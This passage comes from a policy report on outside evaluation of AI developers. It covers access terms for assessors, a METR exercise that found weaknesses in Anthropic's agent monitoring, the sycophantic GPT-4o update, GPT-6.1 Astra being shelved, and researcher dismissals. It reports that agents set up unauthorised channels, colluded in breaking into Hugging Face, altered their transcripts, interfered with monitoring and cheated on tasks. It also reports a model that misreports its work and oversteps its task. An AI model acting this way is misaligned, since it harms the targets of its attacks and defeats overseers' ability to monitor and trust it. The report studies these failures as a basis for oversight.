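| Length | Four months | Continuous |
| Access to staff | Employees selected by OpenAI | The same as for employees who do similar work |
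| Refusal of information | For technical, security or intellectual property reasons | Only for a specific reason, which the developer shares with the evaluator |
| Public reports | Two | A detailed report at least every quarter |
| Redaction | Confidential information, including evidence, but no finding merely for being unfavourable | A narrow right to remove sensitive information; the evaluator keeps editorial control and marks redactions that matter |

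The terms are closest on redaction, and two reports in four months would also meet the quarterly standard while the project lasts. The terms differ most on length and access to staff. Apollo's assessment would not have to cover all three recommended subjects alone, and METR and Transluce add work on alignment and monitoring. But agents' security permissions, which Charnock and colleagues consider central to managing the risks of internal use, are not the stated subject of any of the four.

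Charnock and colleagues also want the developer to make a named senior employee accountable for its response, to send serious concerns to the board or another oversight body, and to publish a plan saying which recommendations it will adopt. These steps would help findings reach people who can delay a release, which matters more for safety than whether the public can read them.

### Pay and cooling-off periods

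The four assessors don't all have the same financial relationship with OpenAI. METR takes no fee, while Apollo usually charges the market rate. This difference matters in judging how independent their reports are, but it isn't enough reason to dismiss Apollo's, because Apollo has strict rules on other ties.

OpenAI has a protocol for cooling-off periods, which restrict the jobs an evaluator can take for a time after an assessment. Charnock and colleagues list these periods as a way to protect a developer's trade secrets, and CNA notes that AI companies fear evaluators could take such secrets to a rival. Brundage and colleagues propose them to protect the auditor's independence. To keep evaluators candid, the restriction has to cover jobs at the company they assess. An evaluator who could not join a rival for a year but could join OpenAI the next day would have more reason to please OpenAI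 than one with no restriction.

### The critics and OpenAI's reply

Many AI safety researchers told NPR that the programme falls well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that the scopes are very narrow and that only two of the four assessors seem to have permission to talk to employees, who "help you find your blind spots". She also objected that none of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

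Tomek Korbak, one of the three people OpenAI dismissed in October, had been the company's technical contact for the two groups that investigated the Hugging Face break-in. He called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" and said OpenAI now wants to abandon it quietly. Korbak is in a dispute with his former employer, but his complaint about access can be checked against Apollo's published terms, which do limit access to agreed subjects and selected staff.

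Mowshowitz agrees that OpenAI has not kept the promise but takes a more favourable view. He considers the four groups credible and their projects valuable, and points out that nobody forced OpenAI to admit them. OpenAI linked the programme to its commitments under the White House Accord, the voluntary agreement that AI companies signed in September. Mowshowitz thinks the programme may well satisfy those commitments, but worries that the company is retreating from Altman's stronger pledge.

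OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list and can request official statements about things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors have deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

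By November, OpenAI could have followed the AI Evaluator Forum's minimum conditions for embedding or the detailed terms set out by Charnock and colleagues, though it is right that the industry has not agreed on a standard. Starting small is reasonable for a first project that involves trade secrets, but that is a weaker reason for controlling whom assessors can talk to, since a conversation with an unapproved employee needn't involve any more secrets than one with an approved employee. A good test of OpenAI's intentions would be how often it agrees when assessors ask to talk to more people.

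### What Anthropic has done since September

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made his pledge before Altman and committed the company to an ongoing arrangement. Anthropic now has two quite different kinds of outside evaluator. METR's embedded team has nearly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, which is much closer to Charnock and colleagues' standard than Apollo's terms at OpenAI are. METR has published an assessment of how far AI speeds up Anthropic's research, and NPR reported that it raised public concern, so the arrangement has not stopped METR from publishing unwelcome news.

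The proposed conflict-of-interest rules deal poorly with the other evaluator, Accenture, which is also Anthropic's business partner. Kalkar and colleagues would stop evaluators from selling advice or repairs to the companies they assess, a rule borrowed from accounting. That rule wouldn't obviously stop an evaluator from helping to sell the developer's products to other businesses. A ban on individual shareholdings wouldn't address the conflict either, because the interest belongs to the firm. Compulsory disclosure would reveal the partnership in every report, but only a rule restricting the evaluator's other business with the developer would remove the conflict.

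Kalkar and colleagues also mention tensions over publishing findings in the new embedded arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI. Giving evaluators the same access as employees doesn't settle who can make a finding public, or what happens if the company ignores it. Charnock and colleagues think evaluators should eventually be able to take the most serious unresolved concerns to a government body. According to Kalkar and colleagues, a draft bill that Anthropic floated to Congress would let the government act only after an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk, such as a biological weapon or cyberattack that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. The company would still decide whether to act on serious dangers below that level.

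## Cases from AI companies: inside access, adverse findings and release decisions

When no law forces a company to act on an evaluator's warning, the outcome depends on how the company treats the finding and the people behind it. A few episodes since late 2024 are documented well enough to show what the evaluators knew, what ties they had, what they reported and what happened next. Most of these documented episodes took place at OpenAI. The attention that followed the Hugging Face break-in is probably part of the reason, so the pattern doesn't prove that OpenAI treats evaluators worse than its rivals do.

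### METR at Anthropic, March 2026

A METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the monitoring that Anthropic applies to its own agents, and was the first outsider to assess a frontier developer's internal systems from within the company. METR took no fee, but it needed Anthropic's permission and cooperation for everything it did there.

METR found several previously unknown weaknesses in the monitoring. Charnock and colleagues report that METR described one as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

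This is good evidence that inside access can raise the detection rate, since an outsider who can only send messages to a finished model cannot reach the monitoring. But Anthropic's own engineers knew the infrastructure better than any visitor and had apparently missed these weaknesses. Something besides knowledge must have helped, perhaps a fresh view of the system or three weeks spent only on trying to break it. To find out which, Anthropic would have had to give one of its own engineers the same three weeks without other work.

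The case is a much weaker test of candour, because almost any evaluator would report such a finding. Anthropic gave METR access to look for faults, no release depended on the result, and a company that learns of a gap in its monitoring can close it before anyone exploits it. METR also kept sensitive details out of its public report, so readers have to rely on its judgement of how serious the weaknesses were. Charnock and colleagues, who cite the case in favour of embedded assessments, accept that the assessment covered only a narrow range of Anthropic's internal activity.

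### METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July to August 2026

On 29 July, OpenAI agreed to an independent investigation of the agents that had broken into Hugging Face earlier that month. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe their findings and the terms they worked under in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is Redwood Research's chief scientist. Their investigation was separate from the test of OpenAI's monitoring that the two organisations ran the same summer.

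The investigators were originally due to spend two days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI invited them back twice to fill gaps in the data, for a total of six days. They received about 1.2 million entries from a message board that the agents had set up without permission, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' work, including the agents' written reasoning. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

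The return visits changed the report substantially. For the first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. Selecting transcripts this way overrepresents attackers, so the investigators couldn't use them to estimate what share of the agents took part. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the message board, whether or not they joined the attack. With these broader records, the investigators estimated that over 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack quickly joined in. Charnock and colleagues cite this as an example of the benefit of working on site, where evaluators can ask how a company assembled its data and request better data.

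Six days was still very little time to read 1,300 transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens. At 250 words a minute, a person needs about 50 hours to read one million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words. Even if every transcript were only that long, reading them all would take 65,000 hours, or more than 30 working years. The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 worth of free credits from OpenAI.

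Wijk and colleagues were independent of OpenAI, but their main tool was GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the incident and ran about 5 per cent of the agents involved. They found that it often accepted the viewpoint of the agents whose transcripts it was summarising, which may have made the agents' behaviour look more innocent than it was. It also made errors that they took some time to catch, and they can't rule out that it misled them on purpose.

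The investigators couldn't run the unreleased model behind the other 95 per cent or so of the agents. OpenAI said this model was unavailable to its own researchers too. The investigators could request data from OpenAI's systems but couldn't search those systems themselves. The transcripts also had gaps, and agents had altered small parts of about 7 per cent of them.

Before the work began, the agreement limited the investigators to seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why. They could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the security breach, the company's own inquiry or its plans to prevent a repeat. OpenAI also restricted the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, although agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May. The investigators therefore couldn't say whether the attack was part of a wider pattern.

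One of the seven questions, added at OpenAI's request, was whether the design of the cybersecurity test had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The investigators found that it had, because many of the tasks could not be completed in the intended way, which led agents to look for ways to cheat. This finding is useful to anyone who designs such tests, but it also shifts some of the blame onto the test, while the agreement kept OpenAI's safeguards out of the discussion.

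METR and Redwood took no payment and spent the credits on the investigation. OpenAI's influence came mainly from its control over publication. It could remove any non-public information from the report except the general scope and terms of the work. The investigators could say where they thought something important was missing, and they marked one such gap, which concerned how OpenAI had trained and used the unreleased model. They also changed some of the report's structure, emphasis and tone after comments from OpenAI. Since only the final version is public, readers can't tell whether those changes made the report clearer or milder.

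Even so, the published report was damaging, and it made the scale of the incident public despite OpenAI's restrictions. It revealed that some 1,200 agents that should have had no contact with one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The strongest criticism of the investigation concerns what it left out, and the investigation's title includes the word "brief". Many people in AI safety responded by asking for longer and broader access, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*.

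### GPT-4o and the testers' doubts, April 2025

Neither METR investigation tested whether a company would hold back a product because of an evaluator's findings. OpenAI had faced that choice a year earlier with an update to GPT-4o, then a leading model in ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

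OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is the main source for what happened before the release. The update did well on automated tests of its behaviour, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. OpenAI also had experienced staff talk to the model at length, which it calls "vibe checks". Some said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, though none explicitly named sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but OpenAI did not require models to be tested for it before release.

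These testers worked for OpenAI and presumably stood to gain from its success, but they still reported their doubts. Managers had to weigh a vague worry against encouraging numbers, and they released the update because users had liked it. OpenAI later called this "the wrong call". The warning would have been just as vague if the testers had been independent. A test for sycophancy might have turned their unease into a finding that was harder to dismiss.

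The case counts against the idea that data from real users always improve judgement, because those data favoured the release. OpenAI had begun to train the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and its user trials relied on measures that included the same ratings, so a model that had learned to win approval would naturally do well in them.

Knowing what people used ChatGPT for would have helped more. OpenAI says people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more often than they had a year earlier, and that this had not been a main focus of its safety work. Flattery can do far more harm to someone deciding whether to cut off their family than to someone who wants a recipe. An evaluator who knew how common such conversations had become would have had a reason to test for sycophancy.

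Public use exposed the fault quickly. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had seen enough evidence of the fault to change the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version. It then promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let faults such as deception or unreliability block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions. Production evaluations, which rerun real users' conversations using a new model, might also have caught the problem.

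Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* treats the missing test and the testers' doubts as signs that OpenAI released the update too early. OpenAI presents the release as a misjudgement of mixed evidence. Both interpretations rely on the company's own account, which doesn't give the number of testers who had doubts or explain how strongly they objected.

### The dispute over testing time

About two weeks before the GPT-4o update, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests of its newest models from months to days. People familiar with the work told the newspaper that testers had six months to test GPT-4 before its release in 2023, while some had less than a week to test o3. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that testers discovered some of its dangerous abilities only after two months.

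OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work more efficient and that it tested its models thoroughly for catastrophic risks. Automation does save time on tests already written, but it helps less with problems nobody has thought of. In the GPT-4o case, the automated tests looked good while the people who talked to the model had doubts. The newspaper's anonymous sources described a risk of missing something, rather than a particular danger that OpenAI had missed. Their account is therefore evidence that the testing was less likely to detect problems, but it doesn't show that anyone concealed a finding.

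### GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026

OpenAI chose differently with GPT-6.1 Astra, shelving a release planned for October 2026 in ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the decision followed internal tests that found the model more deceptive than its predecessor. The model did not always accurately report what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its assigned task without asking. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on either point.

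The evaluators of GPT-6.1 Astra were OpenAI employees, with inside knowledge of the company and financial ties to it. They reported an unwelcome result weeks before the planned launch, and OpenAI scrapped the launch in response. The case shows that commercial ties do not always silence internal evaluators. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* calls it a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds.

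In this case, though, OpenAI's commercial interest did not clearly favour release. Businesses don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work, so many of the people most exposed to the fault would have been paying customers. However, a model that gave good advice on making a virus could satisfy its customers while endangering other people. An evaluator who warned about that would be asking the company to give up revenue to protect people who aren't its customers.

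Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a subtler commercial pressure. The new model was less "lazy", meaning it was less inclined to give up when a task became hard. OpenAI had to weigh this persistence, which customers value, against the risk that a more persistent agent would carry on when it ought to stop and ask.

OpenAI's circumstances also made it easier to hold the model back. It already had GPT-6 Astra on the market and was under heavy scrutiny over its agents' break-ins, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had backed calls for slower development earlier that month. In a quieter year, a company with nothing else to sell might have resisted the same finding more strongly. GPT-6 Astra was not especially restrained either, since Mint notes that the AI Security Institute found it more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised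 attacks in simulations.

Jain told the Wall Street Journal that the new model had done worse than the old one in two safety evaluations, but the newspaper did not name the evaluations. Without the names or the scores, outsiders can't judge whether the model failed badly or narrowly, or whether OpenAI would have released an earlier model with the same results.

### Why the public cases are a skewed sample

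The GPT-4o and GPT-6.1 Astra cases show that OpenAI has overridden its testers' doubts and has also acted on their findings. They can't show how often it does either, because outsiders learn of only some adverse findings, and those are not a random selection.

Suppose evaluators at several companies make 100 serious adverse findings. The companies act on 60 of them and publicise half of those, because it reflects well on them. They override the other 40, and four of these become public through leaks or visible harm. The public then knows of 34 cases, and the company acted on the finding in 30 of them, or 88 per cent, whereas the share across all 100 findings is 60 per cent.

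The distortion can also make companies look less cautious than they are. If the companies keep nearly all their delays private and publicise only three, the public will know of seven cases, three of them delays, and conclude that companies override most warnings. A delay can pass unnoticed if nobody outside the company knew the planned release date. For example, Zico Kolter testified that OpenAI's board committee had formally asked for delays twice, but his statement doesn't identify the models or what was wrong with them.

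Cases that become public through visible failures provide little evidence about rare dangers. The GPT-4o case came out because millions of people could see the fault within days and OpenAI had to explain why it was withdrawing an update. If the testers had doubted a safeguard against biological weapons and nobody had yet tried to defeat it, there would have been no withdrawal and probably no public account. The investigation of Boeing had a similar bias, since it began with two crashes and worked backwards.

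A better estimate would need a complete list of the serious doubts that evaluators raised before each release, with the company's response to each. An auditor with access to internal records could draw a random sample from that list. The list would still omit problems that evaluators noticed but never wrote down.

### OpenAI's money behind FrontierMath

A financial tie can also stay hidden when the test results are public. Epoch AI, a research institute, created FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems for measuring what AI models can do. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had achieved a record score of more than 25 per cent. Epoch AI disclosed only around then that OpenAI had funded the project.

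Epoch AI later acknowledged that its contract had prevented it from disclosing OpenAI's role earlier. It also acknowledged that it should have been more open with the mathematicians who wrote the problems, some of whom had not known about that role. OpenAI also had access to many of the problems and solutions. Epoch AI said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train models on them, and that Epoch AI was keeping a separate set of problems that OpenAI could not see.

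Despite the funding, Epoch AI published a lower score than OpenAI had claimed. In April 2025 it tested the public version of o3 and reported a score of about 10 per cent. The two tests used different versions of the model and different amounts of computing power, so the lower score doesn't show that OpenAI's claim was false.

This case is only indirect evidence about risk evaluation. A developer wants a high score on a mathematics test, but a high score on a test for dangerous abilities can delay a release. Also, no product release depended on Epoch AI's findings. The case does show that a contract can hide a developer's funding from both the people who contribute to a test and the people who read its results.

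### Three dismissals at OpenAI, October 2026

Jobs matter more than grants to a developer's own evaluators. In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety or on making models follow human intentions. Balesni and Korbak had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the main technical contact for METR and Redwood. So the two were among the few people who knew both how OpenAI used its agents and what the outside investigators wanted to find out.

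All three had also publicly criticised the pace or safety of AI development. On his blog, thezvi, Mowshowitz quotes a post in which Korbak said he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy that he was allowed to say so.

The table gives the researchers' accounts of why they lost their jobs, from KJZZ and The Indian Express (2026).

| | Reason the researcher reports | The researcher's response |
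|---|---|---|
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared the company's intellectual property |
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning |
| Wang | She accessed an executive's email | She had once needed the access for work and could not get the IT department to remove it |

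Korbak says OpenAI gave him its reason only verbally, without details of what he had allegedly said or when. OpenAI says an investigation found that all three had violated clear policies on sensitive information. It told NPR that they did so more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In a public statement, it cited "a significant breach of trust" that the researchers' letter did not mention, and it denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns. METR declined to comment.

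It is hard to decide between these accounts while OpenAI withholds the details. It may have good reasons, since employers seldom discuss individual dismissals and a full explanation could reveal the information it wants to protect. The researchers also have an interest in their own version. Both accounts could be partly true if the three broke a rule that OpenAI enforced more strictly against its critics than against others. To test that, an independent reviewer would have to compare how OpenAI treated them with how it treated employees who mishandled similar information but hadn't criticised the company or worked with evaluators.

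Mowshowitz reports that most outsiders who discussed the dismissals believed the researchers. He points to the earlier case of Leopold Aschenbrenner, who says OpenAI used a pretext to dismiss him for taking security concerns to its board. Similar past complaints are a reason for suspicion, but they don't establish what happened this time.

The reporting rate may depend more on what colleagues believe about dismissals than on what actually happened. Suppose an engineer has $2 million in shares that she would lose if OpenAI dismissed her. If she thinks that speaking frankly to an outside evaluator carries a 1 per cent risk of dismissal, her expected loss from doing so is $20,000. If three dismissals raise her estimate to 10 per cent, the expected loss rises to $200,000, even if OpenAI had excellent reasons for all three. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why a vague explanation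 of the dismissals discourages frankness. An engineer who doesn't know which rule the three broke can't be sure that she isn't breaking it herself.

In a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership, the three wrote that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak and work as they had before. No survey has tested this impression, whereas Boeing employees reported such fears in a company survey. The three asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside evaluators, to preserve people's ability to monitor how models reason, and to support open discussion with outside researchers. They also wanted clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety groups.

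OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the recommendations and, in November, let in four outside assessors. The researchers' fear that it would use the dismissals as an excuse to cut ties with METR has therefore not come true. But the terms for Apollo, one of the four, let OpenAI choose which employees the evaluators may speak to. This gives employees a clear rule, though it is narrower than the one intended in the letter.

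### California's lawsuit, November 2026

A state can demand information that a voluntary evaluator can only request. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation after the Hugging Face attack, served OpenAI with a subpoena and, on 16 November, sued the company. According to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the suit accuses OpenAI of unfair business practices and creating a public nuisance. No court has ruled on either claim.

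The state alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and still tested them without proper safeguards or oversight. In the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026), Bonta blames an internal culture that puts "growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". If he is right, OpenAI's main problem was failing to act on what it knew. The state also accuses the company of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). This matches the dismissed researchers' complaint, but it isn't independent evidence unless the state produces witnesses or documents.

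California says that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR notes that this is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly and more than outside researchers had found. OpenAI reported these cases itself, and they may include trivial incidents and attacks that didn't succeed. If the figure is accurate, OpenAI knew of many incidents that outsiders had missed, and it revealed the total to an authority with legal powers before it told the public. The total could be higher, because the attorney general's office says that OpenAI still hasn't answered its detailed questions.

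OpenAI responded that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has found. In the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the technical and independent reports the company had published since the attack and to its stronger safeguards. Anthropic and Meta have also admitted that their models broke into other organisations' systems. This makes it less likely that the incidents came only from OpenAI's culture, but it doesn't rebut the claim that OpenAI misled the public about its own safety.

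The lawsuit could also make companies less willing to give outside evaluators access. California based part of its case on OpenAI's own disclosures, including an October report that agents inside the company had been able to interfere with monitoring. The state wants the court to impose penalties and make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. Other developers might decide it is safer to publish less or to never invite outsiders who might find problems.

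Charnock and colleagues foresaw this problem, arguing that if assessments stay voluntary, developers who agree to them take on legal risks that others avoid. Courts can also demand evaluators' notes and reports. A federal judge, for example, ordered Capital One, an American bank, to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators agree in advance to tell the developer about any such demand, where the law allows, and to ask the court to keep sensitive material confidential. That would help to protect trade secrets, but a finding that a safeguard failed could still count against the developer in court. Making assessments compulsory would at least remove the advantage of refusing them.
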